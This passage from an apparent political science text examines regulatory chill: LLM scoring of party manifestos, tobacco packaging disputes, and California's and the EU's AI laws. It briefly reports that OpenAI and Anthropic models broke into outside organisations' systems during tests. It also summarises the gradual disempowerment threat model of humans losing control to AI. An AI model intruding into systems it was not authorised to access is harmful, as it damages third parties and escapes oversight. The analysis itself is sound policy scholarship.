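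Corti and Siraj attribute most of this gap to the difference between what parties promise and what they do, since the experts also knew how the parties had behaved. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the models were given the same sentences and still produced different scores. On environmental protection, Anthropic's Claude gave scores 0.48 points greener than the experts' scores, and the other two models gave scores 0.87 points greener. A constant shift does not affect the spread between parties, but it would mislead anyone who combined scores from different models. It is also unclear whether the results would be as good for economic policy.

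Models do much worse when they have to rely on memory. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much attention eight Japanese and South Korean parties had given to various issues, without showing them the manifestos. They scored the answers against the Manifesto Project's codes and compared the results with the score from always giving the same answer.

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
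|---|---|---|
| Name the party that emphasised an issue most, out of four | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level of the correct answer | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models were good at ranking parties but worse than a fixed guess at placing them. Their placements were usually too high, and they called an issue a moderate or core priority 72 percent of the time when the true figure was 34 percent. Attia and Chudziak suggest that the models' training text contains many comparisons between parties but very few measurements. A study of convergence needs measurements, because knowing that one party is to the left of another does not show whether the distance between them has shrunk.

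When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6 percent. The models only had to repeat these answers, so the result confirms little more than that they understood the scale. Most of the models tested were well behind the best available by late 2026, so newer ones may place parties more accurately.

In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine language models rate political parties in the Middle East and North Africa, many of which have never published a manifesto. The models agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gara warns that they may still be wrong, because models trained on overlapping text can share a bias. In an early trial, giving a model documents to cite changed the ratings more than switching to a different model did.

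Shared bias is a particular risk in research on convergence, because so much has been written about how social democrats moved to the centre. Corti and Siraj told their models to ignore party names but left the names in the prompt. A model given the party's name might score Labour's 1997 manifesto as moderate partly because thousands of articles describe it that way. Researchers could check for this by removing names and dates from the text, and by having people code a sample of manifestos from each decade to see whether the model's errors change over time.

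## Tobacco packaging and the threat of investor lawsuits

The fear of lawsuits should be easier to measure than the fear of capital flight. A health minister who fears a lawsuit from a tobacco company can often name the company, the treaty it would use and the rough cost of a defence, and ministries write such estimates down. A party that drops a promise because it fears investors is usually guessing at a general reaction, such as lower investment or a weaker currency. Researchers have looked for the fear of lawsuits in interviews, cabinet papers and statistics on hundreds of legal claims.

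They are looking for regulatory chill, which occurs when a government drops, weakens or delays a rule because it fears legal claims by investors.

### How investors sue governments

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor bring a claim directly against the government of the country where it has invested. This right comes from treaties. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill*, count about 2,350 investment treaties in force between pairs of countries, and another 310 broader agreements with investment chapters. In most of them, governments promise fair treatment to investors from the other member countries, and compensation if they take those investors' property. Domestic companies can't bring these arbitration claims and have to use the ordinary courts.

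A claim normally goes to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and the third is usually a joint choice. They can order the government to pay compensation, but they generally can't make it repeal a rule. Governments spend almost US$5 million on average to defend a case at the World Bank's arbitration centre, and investors received about $16 million on average in 159 published awards up to January 2012. A few awards are far larger. One tribunal ordered Ecuador to pay the oil company Occidental almost $1.8 billion, roughly the size of the country's health budget, though a later ruling reduced the sum. A 1% chance of losing $1.8 billion is an expected loss of $18 million, which is more than the average award.

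Ministers also find it hard to judge how likely they are to lose. The treaties use vague language, and tribunals don't have to follow earlier decisions. In 2001, two tribunals ruled on claims over the American investor Ronald Lauder's stake in a Czech television company and reached opposite conclusions.

### Philip Morris against Australia and Uruguay

In December 2012, Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco. According to *Plain packaging of tobacco products* (Cohen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), packs could not carry logos and had to have a drab green-brown background, large health warnings and the brand name in a plain font. Philip Morris had already brought a claim against Australia through its Hong Kong company, under a 1993 treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. It was also pursuing a claim against Uruguay, where health warnings had to cover 80 percent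 of the front and back of each pack and companies could not market some cigarettes as less harmful than others.

Philip Morris lost both cases. In December 2015, the tribunal in the Australian case refused to hear the claim because the company had rearranged the ownership of its Australian business to use the treaty. As Donaldson noted in *Australia won on plain packaging* (2016), this left open whether plain packaging was lawful. The tribunal in the Uruguayan case upheld Uruguay's two packaging rules in July 2016, six years after the dispute began. Uruguay would probably have struggled to defend itself without money from Michael Bloomberg, the American billionaire and anti-smoking campaigner.

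Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) took the two victories as evidence against regulatory chill. Those victories show that a government can keep a tobacco rule and win the case. But other governments had to decide before they knew the results, and New Zealand's government published its reasons for waiting.

### New Zealand's reasons for waiting

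In March 2012, health officials recommended that New Zealand copy Australia's tobacco packaging policy, subject to consultation. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2012) put the cost of introducing the policy at about NZ$200,000. It also warned of a "reasonably high risk" of a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) or a claim by an investor. Defending a WTO case would cost NZ$1.5 million to NZ$2 million, and an average investment arbitration would cost NZ$3 million to NZ$6 million. Even if New Zealand won, an arbitration could cost 15 to 30 times as much as introducing the policy.

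New Zealand's Cabinet approved plain packaging on 18 February 2013. According to its minute, *Plain Packaging of Tobacco Products* (New Zealand Cabinet 2013), ministers found the weight of evidence "strongly in favour" of the policy but noted that enactment "could be delayed until the Australian cases conclude". Tariana Turia, the minister responsible, said the next day in *Govt moves forward with plain packaging of tobacco products* (Turia 2013) that the government would "wait and see what happens with Australia's legal cases". Two tobacco multinationals opposed the policy but welcomed the postponement, according to *Multinationals oppose plain packs plan but applaud ‘pragmatic’ postponement* (Tobacco Reporter 2013).

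The cabinet wanted the policy, said so in private and in public, and gave the legal risk as its reason for possible delay. Researchers rarely get such direct evidence of strategic restraint. When they use process tracing, they usually have to reconstruct a government's preferences and reasons from interviews given years later.

The minute is less clear about whom the ministers feared. It mentions both trade and investment agreements, but records that New Zealand might wait for "certainty regarding WTO legal implications". Only governments can bring WTO cases, and a government that wins can demand an end to the offending rule rather than compensation. The cabinet might still have waited even if no treaty had let investors sue New Zealand. Scholars who cite the country as an example of chill caused by investors' claims probably attribute too much to those claims.

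The dates also make it hard to say how long fear delayed the law.

| Date | Legal disputes | New Zealand's law |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Cases against Australia and Uruguay under way | Cabinet approves the policy |
| December 2013 | Five countries now challenging Australia at the WTO | Cabinet approves a bill for introduction |
| August 2014 | Cases continue | Parliamentary committee recommends passing the bill |
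| December 2015 | Philip Morris loses against Australia | Bill still awaits its second reading |
| July 2016 | Philip Morris loses against Uruguay | Bill still before parliament |
| September 2016 | WTO ruling still to come | Parliament passes the bill |
| March 2018 | WTO ruling not yet public | Law takes effect |

About two years passed between the committee's report and the final vote. Crosbie and Thomson blame legal threats from the industry for the delay, according to Scoop's *Tobacco industry stalled New Zealand plain packs legislation* (2018). The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Standardised Tobacco Product Packaging* (2015), a paper for ministers, described the bill as moving on "standard parliamentary timeframes". A general election in September 2014 took up part of the time. Both accounts could be partly right, since a government in no hurry can let a bill wait its turn without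 formally postponing it.

The 2015 paper calculated that waiting for the WTO to finish before drafting any regulations could delay plain packaging until 2019. It found "no clear need to delay", because Australia's rules seemed to be working and other large countries were going ahead. To reduce the risk without stopping work, it proposed that the bill take effect 18 months after it passed, by which time officials expected to know the result of any WTO appeal. The ruling came later than they expected, but New Zealand kept to its starting date. By 2017, leaks had suggested that Australia would win.

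Britain and Ireland passed their plain packaging laws in March 2015, while the WTO cases were still going on. By that November, nobody had challenged either law at the WTO or in investment arbitration. The comparison with New Zealand resembles Crenson's matched comparison of Gary and East Chicago, and it suggests that New Zealand could have moved earlier without much risk. But European Union law expressly allowed members to adopt plain packaging, which gave Britain and Ireland some legal protection that New Zealand lacked. Tobacco companies also sued the two governments in the British and Irish courts.

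### Three forms of chill

Anticipatory chill is the purest case of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, because officials drafting a regulation take possible claims into account even though no investor has threatened one. If they abandon the regulation early enough, investors never learn that it was considered.

Specific response chill begins with a threat or claim against a particular measure. In the 1990s, tobacco companies argued that Canadian plans for plain packaging would violate the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and entitle them to hundreds of millions of dollars. Parliament abandoned the plans. *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, a review of research on tobacco, alcohol and processed food, cites work that attributes the decision largely to these threats. Such threats are instrumental rather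 than structural power.

A threat can work even if its legal basis is weak. Ghana let a few multinationals mine in protected forests after American, Canadian and South African companies threatened claims. People there at the time told researchers that the government feared the damage a dispute would do to its reputation more than it feared losing. Neither Canada nor South Africa had an investment treaty in force with Ghana, although their companies might have been able to claim under a third country's treaty.

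Cross-border chill occurs when a dispute in one country delays similar rules elsewhere. The political scientist Kyla Tienhaara proposed this category in *Regulatory chill in a warming world* (2018), using the Philip Morris disputes as her example. She argued that the outcome of the cases mattered less than how tobacco companies used them while they were pending. Cases last almost four years on average, longer than a New Zealand parliamentary term, so a delay can easily outlast the government that wanted the rule.

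Waiting can also be sensible. Suppose a claim would cost New Zealand NZ$5 million, and an Australian victory would cut the chance of one from 50 percent to 10 percent. Waiting for that victory reduces New Zealand's expected cost from NZ$2.5 million to NZ$0.5 million, and Australia pays for the test case. Ministers have to weigh this saving against the health benefits lost in the meantime. Such a delay is still regulatory chill, but it is not necessarily a mistake.

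### Asking officials

Anticipatory chill leaves no legal case to count, so researchers have to ask officials about it. For *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, Van Harten and Scott (2016) interviewed 51 insiders in confidence about how ministries in Ontario, Canada, checked environmental proposals before adopting them. Most of the insiders were current or former officials from ministries responsible for trade or the environment.

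They found that the possibility of claims had changed the vetting process and put pressure on decisions. Officials worried about the cost to the government, the political embarrassment and the time a dispute would take. They also worried about their own careers, which an analysis of the government's costs and benefits would miss. But in a chapter also called *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, Scott and Van Harten (2017) add that strong political commitment to a measure could overcome these pressures.

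*A Chilling Effect* (Côté 2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Côté interviewed more than 100 officials about Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation and found "no consistent observable evidence" of chill among regulators.

The two studies' findings may differ because their respondents held different jobs. If trade lawyers raise objections late in the process, an environmental scientist who drafts rules may know little about them. Alternatively, trade officials may exaggerate how much their advice matters. To settle this, a researcher would need to follow the same proposals through both ministries, preferably with dated drafts.

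Interviews in Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan found that regulators paid fairly little attention to the risk of claims, although all three countries had signed many investment treaties and faced several claims. These regulators act as if p in the decision rule were close to zero. Their governments may be highly exposed to claims and still show no anticipatory chill.

### Counting environmental laws

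Interviews and famous disputes cannot establish how common chill is, because researchers tend to choose cases where they already suspect it. Berge and Berger therefore used a United Nations database to count each country's new environmental laws, policies and regulations for every year from 1990 to 2017. They then checked whether the number fell while claims against the country were pending or after it had lost one. Their 2019 draft covers 855 claims against 112 countries, and 133 of the claims challenged an environmental measure.

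They compared each country with itself over time, so that a country wouldn't seem more active just because it published better records. They controlled for income, population, pollution and the worldwide growth of environmental law. On average, neither pending nor lost claims had a clear effect.

The average concealed opposite responses by different governments. As more claims were pending, countries with very capable bureaucracies, such as Canada, Germany and the United States, passed fewer environmental measures, while countries with weak bureaucracies passed more. For example, if three new claims cut one country's output from 20 measures to 17 and raised another's from 10 to 13, the average effect would be zero.

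The draft's explanation is that capable ministries notice a claim against another part of the government and stop to check their own plans. The published version, *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation* (Berge and Berger, 2021), also reports a stronger negative relationship in states with high bureaucratic capacity. This pattern fits the interviews from Ontario, where officials vetted proposals carefully, and from Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan, where they seldom thought about claims.

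The count gives every measure equal weight, so a country that replaced a strict limit on mercury with a weak one would add one to its total, just as if it had done the reverse. Causation could also run from regulation to claims, because governments that regulate more give investors more to sue over. That may partly explain why some countries seemed to pass more rules when they faced more claims.

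Another problem is that the definition of an environmental claim includes disputes over cuts to renewable energy subsidies, which account for many of the claims against Spain and the Czech Republic. A government that fears such claims might keep its subsidies and so do more for the environment.

The study also provides little evidence about anticipatory chill. Every country in the sample had faced at least one claim, and the study measured how each responded as its number of claims changed. If a government had been cautious since signing its first treaty, its caution would be part of the baseline for measuring any change.

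### Tobacco rules during the disputes

Comparing each country only with itself also misses cross-border chill, such as the effect of Australia's dispute on New Zealand. Moehlecke (2020) addressed this in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* by studying how tobacco rules spread between countries while disputes over such rules were pending. As the subtitle indicates, Moehlecke regards the challenge to state sovereignty as limited.

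Investors challenge some tobacco policies and leave others alone, so comparing how quickly the two kinds spread can help measure chill. Suppose 10 percent of the countries without plain packaging adopt it in a normal year, but only 4 percent do so during a dispute. If adoption of smoking bans in restaurants, which nobody has challenged, falls from 10 percent to 7 percent in the same years, something other than the dispute probably explains half of the slowdown in plain packaging. The remaining three points are a better estimate of chill than the full six.

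Even this comparison is limited, because companies choose to fight the rules they most want to stop, so other opponents, such as shopkeepers, may be fighting them too. Plain packaging was also new when the disputes began, and countries are often slow to adopt a policy that nobody else has tried. Records of parliamentary debates can help. *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (2018) uses legislative debates to examine the tobacco disputes in Australia and Latin America, where some countries delayed or reduced their packaging rules. A legislator's mention of a pending lawsuit is better evidence of chill than a gap between two dates, though an opponent of the rule may be using the lawsuit as an excuse.

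### Secret files, silent threats and better drafting

New Zealand published far more than most governments, but it blacked out the most useful parts. It left the cost of a defence in the 2012 impact statement but removed the legal advice. The 2015 paper has a heading for "Litigation risk", but almost all the text beneath it is blacked out. Researchers therefore know part of c, the cost of a claim, but not p, the probability officials assigned to one. Governments have good reason to keep this advice secret, because a company could use their lawyers' doubts against them.

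Statistics based on registered claims understate how often governments give way, because they omit threats that succeed before a claim is filed. Suppose companies threaten to sue over ten rules. Governments drop six of them at once, the companies sue over the other four, and governments then drop one of those. A list of registered claims would show governments giving way in one case out of four, although they gave way in seven out of ten once the threats are included.

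Between 1987 and 2017, governments abandoned nearly 24 percent of the regulations that private investors challenged in arbitration, even though losing would only have required them to pay compensation. That figure omits rules they dropped before an investor filed a claim, and includes some they would have dropped anyway, perhaps after an election. To estimate the effect of the claims, a researcher would need to know how often governments abandoned similar rules that nobody challenged.

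Canada's plain packaging plan in the 1990s might have failed even without the threats of investor lawsuits. The country's Supreme Court had struck down much of its tobacco advertising law in 1995, so ministers had reasons for caution unrelated to NAFTA. Governments also sometimes refuse to give way. Canada and the United States kept bans on harmful chemicals despite investors' claims, and South Africa kept its affirmative action policy when an Italian-owned mining business challenged it.

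Legal advice can change a rule without weakening it. In August 2013, the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Tobacco Plain Packaging* proposed to make clear that tobacco companies could still own, register and defend their trade marks, though they could not use them to decorate packs. It also proposed a precise statement of the law's health purpose. These provisions would help in a legal dispute but would not change the drab look of the pack. Warnings would still grow from 30 percent to 75 percent of the front of the pack.

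A researcher comparing drafts could easily mistake such changes for chill. A better test is whether a change made the rule less effective. A smaller warning might do so, but a clause on trade mark registration would not. Some changes are harder to classify. An extra year for companies to redesign their packaging, for example, could be a concession to a possible claimant or just the time printers need.

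### Fossil fuels and countries that leave treaties

Investor claims over climate policy could cost governments more because power stations and oil fields are so expensive. When the Swedish energy company Vattenfall challenged environmental conditions on a coal-fired power station, the city of Hamburg gave it a more favourable permit. The Dutch government, however, kept its law to end coal-fired power generation by 2030 after the German companies RWE and Uniper brought claims over it in 2021. Both companies later withdrew their claims.

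*Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that fossil fuel companies win most of the claims that tribunals fully decide, but points out that these are a small share of all cases. Companies may settle or abandon weak claims and persist with strong ones, so a minister who judged the risk of every threat by their success rate in decided cases would probably be too cautious.

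Countries that leave a treaty could provide a before-and-after comparison, but leaving does not immediately end the threat of lawsuits. The Energy Charter Treaty, which lets energy investors sue governments, protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. Britain left in April 2025 and the European Union in June. Italy had left at the start of 2016, and the British oil company Rockhopper sued it the following year over a refused offshore drilling project, winning about €190 million in 2022. A committee annulled that award in June 2025 because of a fault in the tribunal's composition, without deciding that Italy had been right to refuse the project.

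The 20-year rule makes a simple comparison of Britain before and after 2025 misleading, but it allows a better comparison between old and new projects. An oil field that already had investors when Britain left can keep its protection until 2045, while one that attracts its first investment in 2027 gets none under this treaty. If fear of claims had been holding ministers back, we would expect them now to tighten the rules on new projects more than those on old ones. But they might also do this because new projects have no existing workers to protest. Comparing Britain with a country that stayed in the treaty would help separate the two explanations, unless Britain left because it already planned tougher rules.

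## Rules for AI companies in California and the European Union

An AI company can move its offices or refuse to sell a product, while the owner of an oil field cannot move the field, so the owner's strongest threat is often a treaty claim. California and the European Union both set out to regulate the developers of the largest AI models, and both ended up with weaker or later rules than they first planned. Both published their drafts, so researchers can see what lawmakers gave up, which nobody could do for Gary's missing clean air ordinance.

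### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), its main provisions would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn their models off. They would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

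The bill became weaker before it reached the governor. In August 2024 Wiener accepted several changes that the AI company Anthropic had requested by letter. He dropped a proposed state agency for the most advanced models, criminal penalties for lying about a safety plan, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before harm had occurred or become imminent. Lobbying best explains these concessions, since Wiener made them within weeks of the letter. Other companies still wanted to defeat the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

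Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought the bill ignored whether a system was being used for something risky, and that it might curtail innovation. He rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to Congress. But he began by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

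Many opponents thought the bill was bad on its merits. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models would harm open-source projects and university research. Someone could believe this without expecting any companies to leave California. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. He also said he worried about the state's competitive position, so his remarks fit both a sincere objection and a fear of losing companies.

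### What SB 53 left out

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required | Required, mainly as public disclosure |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days in most cases |
| Liability | State could sue over harm or an imminent threat | Civil penalty for breaking the law's own rules |
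| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
| Duties on companies that rent out computing power | Included | Dropped |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included |

The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would both boost innovation and protect the public. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives a less flattering explanation, reporting that SB 1047 had alarmed prominent politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about antagonizing Big Tech.

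Wiener wrote both bills, a year apart, so SB 1047 is good evidence of what he would have proposed if he had not expected another veto. He dropped liability and the shutdown rule after seeing what Newsom would reject, so he was anticipating the governor's reaction rather than the companies'. He may also have changed his mind about some of the provisions. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group that Li helped lead, and its June 2025 report recommended transparency and whistleblower protection.

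It is harder to establish whether Newsom feared the companies. His main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it applied only to the largest models, but he then signed SB 53, whose disclosure rules, according to GovTech, are for large companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That makes the objection weaker evidence of his motives. It could still have been sincere, because a law that only requires disclosure gives less false reassurance than one meant to prevent disasters, and small firms would find the cost of the paperwork hardest to afford.

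The difference between the bills may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a line-by-line commentary on the veto message that SB 1047 had mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. On that reading, Newsom accepted the core of the bill once Wiener had removed the parts that could cost companies most. We would expect this from a governor who feared the companies' reaction, but also from one they had lobbied successfully or one who thought liability was a mistake. His public messages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but his private correspondence with the companies might be.

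### Warnings that companies would leave

OpenAI warned Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. After the veto, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk".

Wiener pointed out a weakness in both warnings at the time. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a company that moved to Texas would have escaped the law only by also giving up its Californian customers. The threat is more believable for people deciding where to found a company, since they might avoid a state with a reputation for strict rules even if its rules would apply to them anyway.

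In Europe, companies could more plausibly threaten to withhold products. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" there if it could not. He withdrew the remark within days, saying OpenAI had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release an upcoming AI model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. But Meta's main dispute was over training on Europeans' data, which falls under older privacy law, so weakening the AI Act would not have settled it.

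Like the business campaigns in Chile, warnings of this kind can make officials cautious about later rules, even if no company repeats them.

### What governments thought they could lose

Officials had large investments in mind. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that building and equipping data centres in the United States will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of American GDP a year.

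Estimates of how much growth depends on this spending vary widely. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Furman warned at the time against concluding, as a politician might, that the economy would have stopped growing without AI. He reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

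A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the extra data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to American output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices increased the estimated effect to about 0.6 percent. If both the building and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

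Economists at the Federal Reserve instead estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annual growth rate in one quarter in early 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). None of these figures include much benefit from using AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on productivity still appeared small.

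In the decision rule from the first section, these figures help determine c, the cost of being punished. An official who relied on the 92 percent figure would have feared a far greater loss than one who read Furman's later estimate. Even half a point of growth greatly overstates what California risked by signing SB 1047, since no one seriously expected a single state law to end the boom. But losing a few companies matters much more to a state than to the country, and national GDP figures do not show that local effect.

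### The postponement of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace its binding rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with codes of conduct. This followed lobbying by European AI start-ups, including France's Mistral. The attempt failed, and the Act still had binding rules for these models when it took effect in August 2024. It also set stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and AI safety parts in lifts.

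In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules for American technology companies. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But on 19 November the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a plan to postpone parts of the Act.

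The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) became law in July 2026. The table lists the main changes that helped companies, with the reasons given in the law.

| Provision | Original AI Act | After the 2026 changes | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | Rules apply from August 2026 | December 2027 | Late standards, guidance and national authorities |
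| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | The same |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level | Burden, especially on smaller firms |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | Machinery law will set equivalent rules by August 2028 | Overlapping laws |
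| Definition of a safety component | Broad | Excludes functions that only add convenience or efficiency | The old wording risked covering systems with little danger |

Late technical standards are a convincing reason to delay the high-risk rules. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what the law means by, for example, an accurate system. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the delay, though a standards body has an interest in presenting standards as important.

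The choice of which rules to delay also supports this explanation. The company heads had asked for a pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The second set took effect on schedule in August 2025, shortly after the Commission had published a code of practice explaining how to comply. If officials had mainly feared that OpenAI or Meta would withhold its models, these were the rules to postpone. They left them alone and delayed rules that affect thousands of European manufacturers and employers. (Postponing the model rules would have required an emergency law, however, since the companies asked only a month before they began.)

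The length of the delay is harder to explain. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to begin soon after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the national governments turned those into fixed dates. If the standards are ready early in 2027, companies will still have until the end of the year. Lawmakers may have chosen fixed dates because they are easier to plan around, or because they wanted to give companies extra time. The Commission changed its position between July and November, while the standards were still late and the lobbying and American pressure continued. Nobody can tell from the published texts which of these persuaded it.

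Lobbying better explains the weaker duty to train staff. Training does not depend on technical standards, and the Parliament and Council cite complaints about its cost from the companies and others they consulted. The evidence does not show whether lobbying also explains the change to machinery law. That law was not one of the two the Commission proposed to amend, so lawmakers added the change during the negotiations. Manufacturers had a motive to ask for it, but two overlapping sets of rules are also a real nuisance.

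Parliament and the national governments gave companies only part of what they wanted. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission had proposed delaying the marking rule until February 2027 for systems already on sale. Parliament and the governments moved that date up to December 2026 and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, among the main changes.

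### Investigations since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose model rules on 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, although a spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

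The Commission's preparations to investigate two of the most important AI companies are good evidence against a general chill, since a government too frightened to regulate these companies would be unlikely to investigate them. But the break-ins also gave the Commission more reason to act. In the terms of the decision rule, b rose, so the Commission might act even if it feared the companies as much as before. If it drops the cases, the reason may again be unclear, because the Act exempts research and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) already dispute how far it reaches.

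### New American proposals

American states kept legislating after the SB 1047 veto. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quotes a policy expert who predicted that others would copy the bill or try something similar. Illinois's legislature passed its own safety bill for advanced models in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois has far fewer leading AI companies to lose than California, so its bill fits the idea that exposure to such losses matters. But California passed a law too, so testing the idea would require comparing how strict many states' laws are.

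Proposals in Congress became stricter during 2026. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors narrowed that provision in July after outside groups objected. By December there were three serious bills, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

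The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would all let the federal government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

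These proposals include liability, which Wiener had dropped in California a year earlier, so fear of AI companies has not kept the subject off the agenda. They are weaker evidence of what a government would dare to enact, because a member of Congress who sponsors a bill with little chance of passing risks much less than a governor who signs one into law. None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

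The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments that six companies signed in September 2026 as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They therefore promised to do something similar to what Wiener had removed from California law.

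The simplest explanation for this preference is that the administration believes burdensome AI regulation is an obstacle in a race with China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces its hostility to such rules through a series of policy documents, beginning in July 2025, that make this argument. But that belief includes a prediction about how companies would respond to regulation. The administration has not ruled out all control either, since Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize what it already does.

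## Detecting a narrower policy space when production relies on AI

AI companies could threaten to leave California or to keep a product out of Europe. A government that used AI to pay pensions and schedule hospital operations would face a more immediate risk, because a rule that interrupted the AI systems would also interrupt those services. Ministers might stop considering such rules even if no company made a threat.

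### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to seize power. In their account, these institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police and army. A government that treats its citizens very badly therefore weakens itself.

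If AI replaces most human labour, governments and firms will no longer need people in this way, and people will also find it harder to steer them deliberately. A strike achieves little when the employer can do without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Competition would push firms and governments in this direction, since those that kept people in charge would fall behind.

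Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure this loss of influence. In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. In politics, they could track the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

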